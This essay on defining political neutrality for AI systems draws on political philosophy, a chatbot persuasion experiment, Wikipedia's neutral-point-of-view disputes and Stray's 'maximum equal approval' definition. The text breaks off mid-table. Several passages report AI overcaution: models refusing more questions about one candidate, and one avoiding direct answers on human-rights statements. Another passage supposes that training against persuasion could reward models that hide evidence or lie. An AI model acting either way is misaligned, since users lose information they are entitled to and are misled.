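# Defining Neutral Outputs for Systems That Serve Groups with Opposed Values

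## What neutrality can mean when users' values conflict

Political neutrality means, roughly, not favouring one side of a dispute over another. People have long expected it of judges, civil servants, mediators and encyclopedias, and political philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. People now also expect neutrality of chatbots, search engines and online voter guides. These systems serve many people who disagree, and some of their disagreements are about values, so they could agree on every relevant fact and still want different things. A system often has to show all of them the same text or ranking, and its designers need some account of what would make that output neutral.

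Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the government should offer school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schooling. The chatbot could decline to discuss the matter, argue for vouchers, set out the case for and then the case against, or list facts such as what vouchers cost and how many pupils use them. People could disagree about whether each of these replies is neutral.

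A refusal takes no position, but it leaves things as they stand, which favors whoever is already ahead. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, repeats an old example in which two children each ask their father to back them in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, he helps neither child, but he knows the older and stronger one will win, so the weaker one will think this an odd form of neutrality.

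Even a one-sided reply can be defended as neutral. If the chatbot argues for vouchers to people who like them and against vouchers to people who don't, it follows the same rule for every user. The developer may also have had no political purpose and only told the system to follow the evidence. Neither defence will do much to convince an opponent of vouchers who sees the chatbot's one-sided reply to a friend who supports them.

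Setting out both cases gives each the same space, and some readers object to that. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed a two-sided reply about school vouchers to an American participant, who saw no other side to present and answered, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

Even a list of true statements, which seems the safest option, can mislead. Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a writer can do this by leaving out key facts, picking unrepresentative examples, or treating some facts as important and others as not. One list could open with the cost to public schools and another with poor families on waiting lists, and both could be accurate in every line.

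### Sides, approval and the approval frontier

Three terms help in recording who objects to what. An output is whatever the system shows, such as a written answer, a ranked list, a label, a note or a recommendation. A side is a group of people who hold the same position on the contested question, whatever their party, so a Republican who opposes vouchers belongs with the other opponents. An approval score measures how far one side approves of an output. Stray and colleagues allow this to be either the share of the side who approve or an average rating. In their own survey they used the average, converting a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" into numbers from 0 to 1. The same score can mean different things in the two versions. A share of 0.65 means that about a third of the side did not approve, while an average of 0.65 might mean lukewarm agreement from nearly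 everybody.

Here are invented average ratings for four replies to the voucher question.

| Reply | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Case for vouchers | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both cases | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Case against vouchers | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Both sides prefer the two-sided reply to the refusal, so approval gives no reason to choose the refusal. Economists would say that the two-sided reply dominates the refusal. The refusal is the only dominated reply, because any switch from one of the other three that pleases one side more pleases the other side less. For example, moving from the two-sided reply to the case for vouchers gains 0.15 among supporters and loses 0.25 among opponents. The three undominated replies make up the approval frontier, also called the Pareto frontier of approval. An output is on the frontier if no other available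 output scores at least as high with every side and strictly higher with at least one.

Neither equal scores nor a place on the frontier is enough to make an output neutral, since the refusal has equal scores but is not on the frontier, and both pieces of advocacy are on it. The proposal called maximum equal approval combines the two conditions by defining a neutral output as the point on the frontier where the scores are equal. The frontier depends on which outputs are available. Without the two-sided reply, the refusal would have been on it, because each one-sided reply scores below 0.50 with at least one group. A frontier drawn from a handful of drafts shows how those drafts compare, and a better draft can push it outward.

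### Neutrality of aim, of effect and of treatment

Gaus remarks in *Liberal Neutrality* that most political philosophers know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is considerable confusion about what neutrality is. The literature concerns states' neutrality between conceptions of the good, meaning people's ideas of what makes a life worth living, but its distinctions apply fairly well to software.

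John Rawls distinguished procedural neutrality, neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), he held that no state could satisfy all three together. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* gives the clearest definitions. A state breaches neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It breaches neutrality of effect when its policy makes one conception more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and it does nothing to offset this. It breaches neutrality of treatment, which Patten added, when its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others. For the voucher chatbot, neutrality of aim depends on why the developer built it to answer as it does, neutrality of effect on what users believe afterwards, and neutrality of treatment on how the reply handles each side.

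Neutrality of aim is too easy to satisfy. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's church because they expect the link to strengthen the state's authority, and who have no view on whether the church's teachings are true. Their purpose favours no religion, yet an official church is plainly not neutral. Similarly, a company that tuned its chatbot to please the majority of its paying customers would have no political motive, but its product would still be slanted.

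Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost nothing satisfies it. Patten points out that dull and unpopular ways of life find it harder to survive when the law protects basic liberties than they would if the law locked people into them. A fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals accept these results and offer the losers no compensation, so they evidently do not believe in a general duty to equalise effects. According to Dai and Xiao, Rawls thought neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible" because educational institutions always influence the social climate, and he thought it futile to try to counteract that influence. Later defenders of neutrality have mostly abandoned neutrality of effect. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) takes the typical view that a law with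 unequal effects can still be neutral if it has a public justification, one that gives each person sufficient reason of their own to comply.

Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality, used a stricter meaning. On Iwasa's account, Raz held that a neutral party helps or hinders each side equally, and does so because the effect is equal. His deepest objection was that neutrality depends on a baseline, and he saw no rational ground for choosing between the two available. Uruguay had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia while they were at war, but suppose it could have sold one side a useful commodity which that side lacked and the other had in plenty. If withholding the commodity counts as a hindrance, Uruguay must start selling it to be neutral, whereas on the ordinary understanding, starting to sell would break its neutrality. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring parties' reasonable expectations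 set the baseline, but Iwasa answers that reasonable expectations differ too.

Measuring a chatbot's effect on a user's beliefs raises the same problem, because it requires a baseline. The baseline could be what the user believed before the conversation, what she would have believed after reading a newspaper instead, or what she would believe if she knew all the evidence. A reply could have no effect relative to one baseline and a large effect relative to another.

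Neutrality of treatment avoids the baseline problem because it compares inputs rather than effects. In Patten's example, a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Softball players and cricketers have the same right to sign up. There are too few cricketers to ever get a game together, but the town has still treated them neutrally. As Patten acknowledges, this approach needs a measure of inputs that is not a disguised measure of effects. Such a measure is easy to find for money or access to a field, but harder to find for text. Two paragraphs of equal length can contain very unequal arguments. If the designer tries to equalise the strength of the arguments, it is not obvious what strength means apart from the power to convince a reasonable reader, which is an effect.

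### A machine that changes nobody's mind

Philosophers gave up on neutrality of effect, but it still appeals to people who worry about software swaying elections. That worry stems largely from one experiment. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered US voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were still the presumptive nominees. They had 695 participants discuss the candidates' policies over five exchanges with one of three chatbots (Claude-3-Opus, Llama-3-70B or GPT-4-Turbo). The other 240 wrote down their own political thoughts without a chatbot. Participants who used a chatbot divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation.

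The average share for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among initially neutral participants, but stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. If each participant counts as one vote for whichever candidate has more than half of the points, Biden's margin grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. The margin changed more than the average because even a small shift toward Biden turns a participant at exactly 50 into a Biden voter, and about a quarter of the neutral group shifted toward him. The chatbots added between 1.5 and 2.3 points compared with the people who only wrote.

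The researchers did not tell the chatbots to persuade anyone, but according to Stray they did ask the chatbots to include their "own subjective thoughts". Without that instruction, the chatbots might have had less influence. The cause of the shift is also unclear. The chatbots' replies leaned towards Biden, but GPT-4-Turbo, whose replies leaned least, had the largest estimated effect compared with the control group, and Llama-3, whose replies leaned most, had the smallest. (The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the ranking could easily be chance.) Among neutral participants, however, more slanted replies were associated with bigger shifts. One Trump supporter moved towards Biden after a conversation and praised the chatbot for not being biased. Potter and colleagues leave the cause open and warn that such effects tend to fade and depend on how close the election is. Still, newer experiments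 cited by Stray and colleagues support the basic finding that conversation with a chatbot can change political attitudes.

A developer could try to train away the effect with a simple method: run the experiment repeatedly with slightly different versions of the model, measure how far each version shifts people's voting intentions, and reward the versions that shift them least. Stray thinks this would work, but that the result would be bad. People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and the training signal does not distinguish a good reason from a trick. If a careful new study of vouchers would sway most people who heard about it, a version of the chatbot that reports the study would score worse than one that leaves it out. Over many rounds, the training would favour systems that hide strong evidence, argue against it, or lie about it. Safety researchers had met the same problem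 in robotics, where a robot that loses points for any change in its surroundings will also resist changes that other people make.

A defender of the idea could require only that shifts cancel out, with as many users moving one way as the other. That would let individuals change their minds, but it does not solve the voucher study's problem. If good evidence favours one side, the chatbot can keep the shifts balanced only by playing down that evidence or making the other side's case look better than it is. There is also reason to think that evidence accounts for much of the persuasion. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* summarises research in which calm, evidence-oriented dialogue persuaded people more than emotional and social tactics did. Removing the persuasion would then mean removing a lot of the information.

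Whether a shift in opinion shows partiality therefore depends on how it came about. Stray distinguishes people who found an argument better from people who never heard the facts or perspectives on the other side.

### Eight approximations

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others and argues that no AI system can achieve it. Its philosophical arguments are that the ideal of neutrality already endorses certain values, such as tolerance and civility, that a moderate view between left and right is also a political position, and that doing nothing favours the stronger party. The last philosophical argument is that nobody could verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. The paper also gives two technical arguments. People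 with biases produce the training data and rate the model's answers, and a model's replies vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still be partial in a given conversation.

They offer eight approximations of ideal neutrality at three levels: the single output, the whole system, and the market of systems, which they call the ecosystem.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
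|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users go without information they may need |
| Output | Avoidance | It offers related information but no answer | Users get confused, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Replies grow long, and weak views gain standing |
| Output | Output transparency | It gives a slanted reply and labels the slant | The slant can still sway a reader who knows of it |
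| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives the same reply whoever asks | It ignores individual needs, and the shared reply may be slanted |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's leaning | It reinforces what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | Disclosure leaves the leanings in place |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users meet contradictory answers and must know which system leans where |

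These do not all approach the same ideal. Uniform neutrality requires the same reply for supporters and opponents of vouchers, while reflective neutrality requires different ones, so a developer can't move toward one without moving away from the other. Reflective neutrality also avoids the original difficulty instead of solving it, since no single output has to be acceptable to both sides. Stray gives a case where reflecting the user's side looks unacceptable. Researchers asked language models which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, and the answer depended on whether they asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

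The levels can also conflict, because refusals that look even-handed as individual outputs can make the system as a whole partial. When Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about the two candidates' policies, the models refused 35.6% of the questions about negative effects of Biden's policies but only 16.9% of the matching questions about Trump's.

Fisher and colleagues also checked which output-level approximations several models of the time used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o gave a range of views in 99.3% of its replies, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without flagging it in about 21%. For statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, however, the researchers had decided beforehand that a model should answer directly rather than neutrally. Claude-3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of these cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%, which they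 counted as excessive caution. They acknowledge that their targets were subjective. They evidently think only some questions call for neutrality, and they needed values to decide which.

### How much the impossibility argument rules out

Does any usable definition survive all this? Much depends on which part of the argument one presses.

Neutrality does rest on values, but Patten shows why this need not undermine it. The United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship, and its conduct would be neutral even though its reason is partial. Similarly, a designer can start from a commitment that some people reject, such as equal respect for users, and derive from it a duty to handle users' views equally. Fisher and colleagues concede something similar when they allow that neutrality in justifying a policy may be possible for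 those who accept values such as tolerance.

The claim that there is no midpoint relies on an argument of Iwasa's. If one person wants −4 units of a good and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is 5 units from each. If a third person wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa says that the state could then get nearer to neutrality only by supplying some absurd quantity like 1,000. Supplying 1,000 does bring the ratio of the distances closer to 1, but it also widens the gap between the best-served and the worst-served person from 5 units to 10. It is also worse than 1 for everybody, so it could never be on an approval frontier. The example does rule out any definition that requires a point equally distant from every position. An approval score instead measures how people react to a reply, and two people who want opposite things about vouchers can both approve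 of a fair description of their disagreement. With three or more sides, exactly equal approval may also be impossible, so a definition has to say how close to equal is near enough.

Intentions and consequences are hard to know, which is an objection to defining neutrality by aim or effect. It is a much weaker objection to defining neutrality by treatment, which anyone can check by reading the reply, or by approval, which a survey can measure. Biased training data and random variation make neutrality hard to achieve, but it can still be defined, and a developer can measure how far a system departs from it over many replies.

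The complaint about inaction is the most interesting one because judging neutrality by approval and judging it by equal treatment can lead to different conclusions. The father who stays out of the quarrel treats both children the same, but the older one will probably approve and the younger one probably won't. An approval score includes the weaker party's objection, which a count of equal inputs misses.

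Fisher and colleagues' argument rules out a system with no influence and no values behind it, and any definition of neutrality that presupposes one. It does not rule out a definition that states what should be equal, between whom, and how to measure it. Stray accepts that AI systems cannot and should not be value-free, and holds that neutrality concerns how they handle competing demands from people with different values. Designers still have to decide which disputes call for neutrality. Fisher and colleagues exempt universal rights, and Patten exempts conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. Someone who holds an exempted view will not regard the exemption as neutral, so the designer will have to defend it on other grounds.

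## Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia's editors have spent 25 years deciding which disputes call for neutrality and whose views count in them. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched the online encyclopedia in 2001, and because anyone can edit it, supporters and opponents of abortion rewrite the same article. An early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy gives a practical reason for neutrality. Two editors who disagree about a claim can reverse each other's changes forever, but they can stop if the article reports who believes each side and why, without asserting either.

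In early 2001, advocates were using Wikipedia's abortion article to trade barbs and could not agree on which arguments belonged there. Editors then added a long account of the moral and legal positions, presenting each one sympathetically with its strengths and weaknesses.

### How editors apply the policy

An editor who doubts the sentence "School vouchers harm public schools" in an article first checks whether reliable sources disagree about it. Reliable sources are, broadly, published works with a reputation for fact-checking, such as academic books, journals and established newspapers. If the sources all agree, the sentence can stay, because editors are supposed to state uncontested facts without attribution, as in "The sky is blue." If the sources conflict, the editor attributes each claim to whoever made it, so that the article states who holds an opinion instead of asserting the opinion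 itself. In one of the policy's examples, an article should not call genocide evil but may report that a named person called it the epitome of evil.

The editor then has to decide how much space each view deserves. Under the rule of due weight, a view gets attention in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the public. Weight includes placement, headings and pictures as well as word count. In 2003 Wales suggested, as a rule of thumb, that editors should easily be able to support a majority view from standard reference works and name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. An extremely small minority's view does not belong in Wikipedia, even if it is true, except perhaps in an article of its own.

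Wikipedians call many views held by very few people "fringe." Wikipedia's article on the Earth does not mention that some people today think the planet is flat. A separate article can describe flat-Earth belief at length, as long as it makes clear that the belief is discredited.

### The disputants and the sources

Editors also have a test for whether they have described a dispute fairly. In the wording Stray quotes, all the major participants should be able to read the article and find their views "presented accurately and as completely as the context permits". The early version of the policy set a harder standard, with "sympathetically" in place of "accurately".

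This test depends on what the disputants think, whereas due weight depends on what reliable sources contain. The early policy allowed for both by basing each view's share of space on its support "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties". The current policy mentions only the sources.

Whether an article allots space by public or expert opinion matters whenever the two differ. Sanger (2015), in an essay on neutrality for the website Ballotpedia, uses the measles vaccine as an example. About 9% of Americans thought it unsafe, but probably less than 1% of doctors and medical researchers did. In a 1,000-word article, the sceptics would get 90 words if space followed public opinion and fewer than ten if it followed medical opinion. Sanger thinks there is also a case for giving them 500.

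The wording would change too. An article weighted by sources might read: "The measles vaccine is safe, and doctors recommend it for children. Some parents refuse it because of unfounded fears." An article written for the disputants might read: "Nearly all doctors recommend the measles vaccine. About 9% of Americans consider it unsafe. They point to children who fell ill after vaccination, and want parents to weigh the risk themselves. Doctors reply that measles is far more dangerous than the vaccine." A sceptic would probably accept the longer text as a fair account of her view and reject the shorter one. Her doctor might agree that the longer text describes medical opinion accurately but still think it misleads parents. The participants' test misses the doctor's complaint because each side judges only how its own view is treated.

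An editor could try to reconcile the two rules by using due weight to determine how much "the context permits", but then the test would no longer constrain anything. The editor could tell the sceptics that the context permits only one short sentence, and could give the same answer to anyone else who wanted more space. The word "major" is just as flexible. Nine percent of Americans is nearly 30 million people, so the sceptics are a major party by headcount, though a negligible one in the medical literature.

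### False balance

False balance means presenting a dispute as more even than the evidence supports. The policy's example is a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a programme of extermination and David Irving disputes this. Both attributions could be accurate, but the sentence still misleads because it names one person for the view of nearly all historians and one for the view of a tiny minority. A reader who knew nothing else would think the question was open.

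Attribution alone can't prevent false balance, and may even cause it. The due weight rule is meant to prevent it by asking editors to indicate how much support each view has, leave out views held by tiny minorities, and report how experts have responded to any fringe view they include. The policy also warns against splitting an article into separate sections for and against, since this can turn it into a debate between proponents and opponents.

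Sanger argues that articles introducing a policy debate should give each side equal space, because their purpose is to let readers reach their own conclusions and giving one side more space implies that it is right. But equal space also implies that informed people are about evenly divided, which would be false for the safety of the measles vaccine. His argument works better for whether a state should make vaccination compulsory, which medical expertise cannot settle because the answer depends partly on how much one values parental choice. Under due weight, editors weigh both factual and moral positions by their prominence in reliable sources, so a moral view that many people hold but few scholars defend in print will get little space.

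### The article on Gaza

The best-known recent dispute over these rules concerns the article now titled "Gaza genocide". According to *Do Wikipedia's co-founders understand NPOV?*, a draft for Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, an editor created the article in December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza", and editors agreed on the shorter title in 2024. The Jewish Journal reports that supporters of the change argued that reliable sources used this term most often, and that a title need not assert that its subject exists (Wikipedia has an article called "Extraterrestrial life"). Opponents replied that many sources documented pushback against the allegation.

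Editors also debated whether an article could mention the genocide in Wikipedia's own voice, as fact and without attribution. Opponents said the claim was too widely disputed, especially as the International Court of Justice had not ruled. According to the Jewish Journal, the editor who closed the discussion in September 2024 judged the arguments in favour much stronger and discarded the argument that scholars had not reached a conclusion.

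By the autumn of 2025 the article's first sentence described the genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". The comparison with extraterrestrial life no longer applied, because the article now stated as fact what its title had only named. An administrator locked the page on 28 October because of editing disputes. On 2 November Wales wrote on the discussion page, in a personal capacity, that the article broke the neutrality policy by stating a "highly contested" claim as fact. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) quotes the opening he proposed, in which governments, NGOs and legal bodies "have described or rejected" the characterisation as genocide.

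Wales relied on the rule that editors must attribute seriously contested claims, while his opponents relied on due weight. The editor Hemiauchenia asked why the UN and human rights scholars should count no more than "obviously partisan" governments and commentators. Another editor, Cortador, pointed out that Wikipedia does not treat the Earth's shape as an open question just because some people dispute it. Wales answered that major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the matter, and that Wikipedians should document the debate without joining it.

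The two camps accepted the same policy but disagreed about whose dissent makes a claim contested. Wales counted governments, while his critics gave most weight to bodies they considered impartial. By then these included a UN inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars, both of which had concluded in September that Israel's conduct was genocide. The flat-Earth comparison overstates the critics' case, because some academics do dispute the finding and the court case was still under way. Wales's sentence is also flawed, because "described or rejected" does not show which way the specialists lean, and under the policy, editors should indicate that. An opening could attribute the conclusion to the UN inquiry and the scholars' association by name, then report Israel's denial. That would meet both complaints, but it would not satisfy an editor who considers the genocide an established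 fact, since the policy also forbids wording that makes settled facts look disputed.

Wales did not get the change he wanted. In November 2026 the article still opened with almost the same sentence, in Wikipedia's own voice. The introduction added that various bodies had recognised the genocide "in either a legal or scholarly sense", and later noted that Israel denied it and that some academics and countries dissented.

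Organisations outside Wikipedia have joined the dispute. The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR, 2025) urged the trustees of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, to block Wales and Sanger from bypassing an editing process that had already involved thousands of edits and comments. *Damage Done*, an October 2026 report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), said that bias persisted across Wikipedia and that nobody had reviewed the work of banned editors. A month later, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) listed the ADL among the groups putting pressure on the site.

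### Sanger's objection to the source rules

Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and has criticised it for more than a decade. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that Wikipedia's rules about sources bias its articles. Articles must cover the "significant" views in "reliable" sources, but people with different worldviews disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable. He argues that if editors settle those questions before considering neutrality, whatever they write will be biased. He calls the resulting outlook GASP, for globalist, academic, secular and progressive. He wants articles to stop taking sides on divisive topics, even where one side dominates academia or the mainstream media, and regards talk of "false balance" as a way of favouring one side.

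Two of Sanger's examples point to different problems. He says that editors at first either kept the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory out of articles or labelled it a conspiracy theory. By his account, an article still called the theory unsupported by evidence in June 2025, although mainstream scientists had come to consider it plausible. If he is right about the scientists, the due weight rule already required editors to report their view, and editors misapplied it. The article "Yahweh" is a harder case. It describes the God of Judaism and Christianity as an ancient deity of weather and war who headed a polytheistic pantheon. Sanger says this is the view of secular professors and that the article ignores religious Bible scholars who disagree. If secular scholarship dominates the sources that editors accept, applying the rule more carefully would make the article more secular.

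Britta Gustafson, an editor for 25 years, replies to Sanger in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). In her experience, due weight makes quarrelling editors look for more and better sources, which improves the article. She admits that less prominent articles don't consistently get this attention. Academic research on Wikipedia similarly finds that articles with many editors of opposing views are at least as neutral as comparable sources, while articles with few or like-minded editors tend to reflect those editors' leanings. This is a good answer to the laboratory example, but it does little to address Sanger's complaint about which sources qualify in the "Yahweh" example.

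A better answer to that complaint is that Sanger needs a cutoff too. He concedes that no encyclopedia can represent every crank. The early policy he wants to revive let editors give minority views less space, and rejected as "bogus" any idea of fairness that puts pseudoscience on a par with science. If reliable sources do not set the cutoff, popularity is the obvious alternative. Sanger is right that the source rules favour some worldviews, but popularity would favour others, depending on whom one counts. His own vaccine example was about neutrality relative to American society, and people all over the world read the English Wikipedia.

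Editors banned Sanger in June 2026 over his conduct, so the ban has no bearing on whether his argument is correct. He had proposed a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, and while editors were discussing whether to allow it, he shared a link to the discussion with his 91,000 followers on X. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that editors saw this as an attempt to sway the outcome, and that Sanger called the proceedings a "kangaroo court".

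Meanwhile, the foundation has been developing a common standard, starting with a working group whose announcement in March 2025 was reported in *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* (JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB, 2025). Risker (2026) presented the group's draft in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, with comments open until 15 July 2026. The draft is a few sentences long and mainly meant for smaller Wikipedias that never wrote their own policy. It requires articles to summarise the information and points of view in reliable sources, and editors cannot override it by consensus. The English Wikipedia would not have to change anything. The draft bases neutrality only on sources, omitting the participants' test and any rule about how much space each view should get.

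### What a chatbot lacks

Anyone who objects to the Gaza article can find the username of whoever wrote each sentence and check that editor's other contributions for bias. They can also read the arguments for the current wording and add their own, as Wales did. Everyone has had years to argue about the same text.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether the war in Gaza is a genocide gets a reply within seconds, and usually nobody else sees it. People who disagree with the reply have no chance to object before the user reads it, and the next user may get a different one. Stray adds that AI is "personal and contextual" in a way that Wikipedia is not, which makes it harder to decide which views to leave out as fringe. A developer who wants a chatbot to pass the participants' test therefore needs another way to learn what the participants would say. Stray's formal version of the test relies on surveying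 them.

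## The definition of neutrality as maximum equal approval

In February 2025 Stray turned the participants' test from Wikipedia into a survey. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. An answer has equal approval if the same percentage of each side says yes, and the neutral answer is the one with the highest equal percentage. If 62% of voucher supporters and 62% of opponents say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and no other answer has a higher equal percentage, the chatbot should give that answer by default.

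Nobody could run a survey before every reply, so Stray suggests surveying people about a sample of questions and training a model to predict what each side would say about new ones. Developers already tune chatbots in a similar way, by training a model on people's choices between pairs of replies and rewarding the chatbot for replies the model rates highly.

As an illustration, Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and regenerated the answer until the model had given three different ones. One leaned towards no, one leaned towards yes, and one listed arguments for both sides. Stray expected the third to come closest to maximum equal approval, but did not survey anyone to check.

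### From "includes my view" to "I approve"

The 2025 article specifies that people should judge whether an answer gives their view a fair hearing alongside the others, even if they would have preferred a different answer. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a research proposal from later that year, words the goal slightly differently, as finding answers that people on all sides endorse as fair at an equal rate. By 2026 the main measure had become agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response." Stray and colleagues also asked whether the response was fair, was biased against the participant's view, included that view, and summarised the issue well. Answers to all five questions correlated, so the team treats them as measures of a single attitude. Earlier research on trust in news had found much the same.

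The questions still differ in principle. When asked "I approve", the doctor in the measles vaccine example can express the complaint that the participants' test missed, but people can also mark a reply down merely for giving their opponents a hearing. The survey shows some sign of this. On average across all the issues, switching from a reply on the participant's own side to a balanced one lowered agreement that the reply was fair by no more than about 2%. Approval fell by somewhat less than 10%, and by much more on a few issues such as abortion. The newer question, about approval, is a harder test, and it partly measures how much people mind hearing the other side.

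### The formal definition

Stray and colleagues write s₁(x, y) for one side's approval score when a chatbot answers prompt x with reply y, and s₂(x, y) for the other side's. P(x) is the approval frontier for that prompt, drawn from all possible replies. The neutral reply, y*, is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance:

y* = arg min f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)), over all y in P(x)

"Arg min" means the reply that minimizes f, which can be any function that encourages balance between the two scores. The paper offers three: the absolute difference between the scores, the absolute value of the logarithm of their ratio, and the maximin function, which is minus the lower score. Minimizing the maximin function makes the lower score as high as possible.

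The functions can rank replies differently. Suppose two replies are on the frontier. Reply A scores 0.80 with supporters of vouchers and 0.60 with opponents, and reply B scores 0.58 with supporters and 0.70 with opponents.

| Measure | Reply A (0.80, 0.60) | Reply B (0.58, 0.70) | Neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, \|s₁ − s₂\| | 0.20 | 0.12 | B |
| Log ratio, \|log(s₁/s₂)\| | 0.29 | 0.19 | B |
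| Lower score (maximin) | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |

Switching from A to B lowers the supporters' score from 0.80 to 0.58 and raises the opponents' score from 0.60 to 0.70. This brings the two scores closer together, but the lower of the two falls from 0.60 to 0.58. Someone who wants the sides treated alike will prefer B, while someone who mainly wants no side badly served will prefer A.

The difference and the ratio can also disagree, because the same gap gives a larger ratio when the scores are low. A reply at (0.90, 0.50) is less equal than one at (0.30, 0.65) by the difference (0.40 against 0.35), but more equal by the ratio (1.8 to 1 against about 2.2 to 1).

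All of these disagreements disappear if some reply on the frontier has exactly equal scores, say 0.65 and 0.65. The difference between its scores and their log ratio are both zero, the lowest either can be. Any other reply on the frontier must score below 0.65 with at least one side, or it would dominate this one, so this reply also has the highest minimum score. The frontier can't contain two such replies, because one that scored 0.70 with both sides would dominate one that scored 0.65 with both.

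### When the frontier misses the line of equal scores

Stray and colleagues argue that the frontier should contain a point where the two sides' approval scores are exactly equal. Any text has countless small variations, each of which might shift a score slightly, so they expect the frontier to be roughly continuous. They also assume that some replies please one side more and some the other. A continuous frontier would then have to cross the line where the scores are equal.

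This doesn't quite follow, because the frontier itself must include replies that please each side more than the other, and the stated assumption doesn't guarantee that. For example, voucher supporters might distrust AI and never rate a reply above 0.70, while opponents go up to 0.90. If every combination of scores up to those limits is achievable, the achievable scores fill a rectangle with its corner at (0.70, 0.90). Some replies, such as one at (0.60, 0.30), score higher with supporters than with opponents, but the corner beats them all. It is the only point on the frontier, and its scores are unequal.

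The rectangle is an extreme case because the same text is best for both supporters and opponents. We would expect some trade-off on a contested issue, but a frontier can have a trade-off everywhere and still never reach equal approval, as one running from (0.70, 0.80) to (0.50, 0.95) does.

In the rectangle, the 2025 and 2026 versions of the definition give different results. The 2025 version requires the same percentage from each side, so the developer would have to make the reply worse for opponents until their score also fell to 0.70, without helping supporters. Philosophers call this levelling down. Under the 2026 version, the developer restricts the choice to the frontier before considering balance, and so selects the corner whichever function they use. That seems clearly better, though the two sides still don't approve of the reply equally, and a developer who calls it neutral should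 publish both scores.

The continuity assumption is also doubtful, because the frontier can have gaps even when the region of achievable scores has none. For example, replies framed around parental choice might reach (0.80, 0.50) at best and replies framed around public schools (0.50, 0.80), with every lower combination available in each family. The frontier would then consist of two isolated points. The best equal reply would score 0.50 with both sides, and either frontier reply would raise one side's score to 0.80 without lowering the other's.

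Economists who study bargaining usually rule out such gaps by assumption. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a couple who can't agree on the park or the movies and toss a coin, so each person's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs from the two outings. A coin toss between the two frontier replies would likewise give each side an average approval of 0.65. A chatbot could do this by sending half its users the argument for vouchers and the other half the argument against, but every user would get a one-sided text. The formal definition scores each reply separately, which excludes coin tosses and leaves the gap in the frontier.

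In practice, developers test only a handful of replies and are unlikely to find one that both sides approve of equally. Bargaining theory has a similar problem. According to *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020), the standard rule for equalising gains may not be well defined when there are finitely many options. Stray and colleagues tested eight replies per prompt and took the frontier reply with the smallest difference in approval as their estimate. The choice of function hardly mattered in their data, since the ratio gave the same results as the difference and maximin changed the winner on about one issue in 20. With few replies, two could also tie on all three functions, as (0.80, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.80) do, and the definition does not determine which to show.

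### The same choice in bargaining theory

Equal approval is one of several ways to pick a point on a frontier, and economists have compared the alternatives since John Nash's work of 1950. In Nash's model, two parties choose among possible agreements, each of which gives a payoff to each party. If they fail to agree, they get a fixed pair of payoffs called the disagreement point. Here the agreements are replies and the payoffs are approval scores, and we assume for now that both sides get zero if there is no reply.

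Let the frontier be a straight line from (0.60, 0.30) to (0.30, 0.90), with supporters' scores first. Along it, opponents gain two points for every point that supporters lose. The best-known rules then give these results:

| Rule | How it chooses | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
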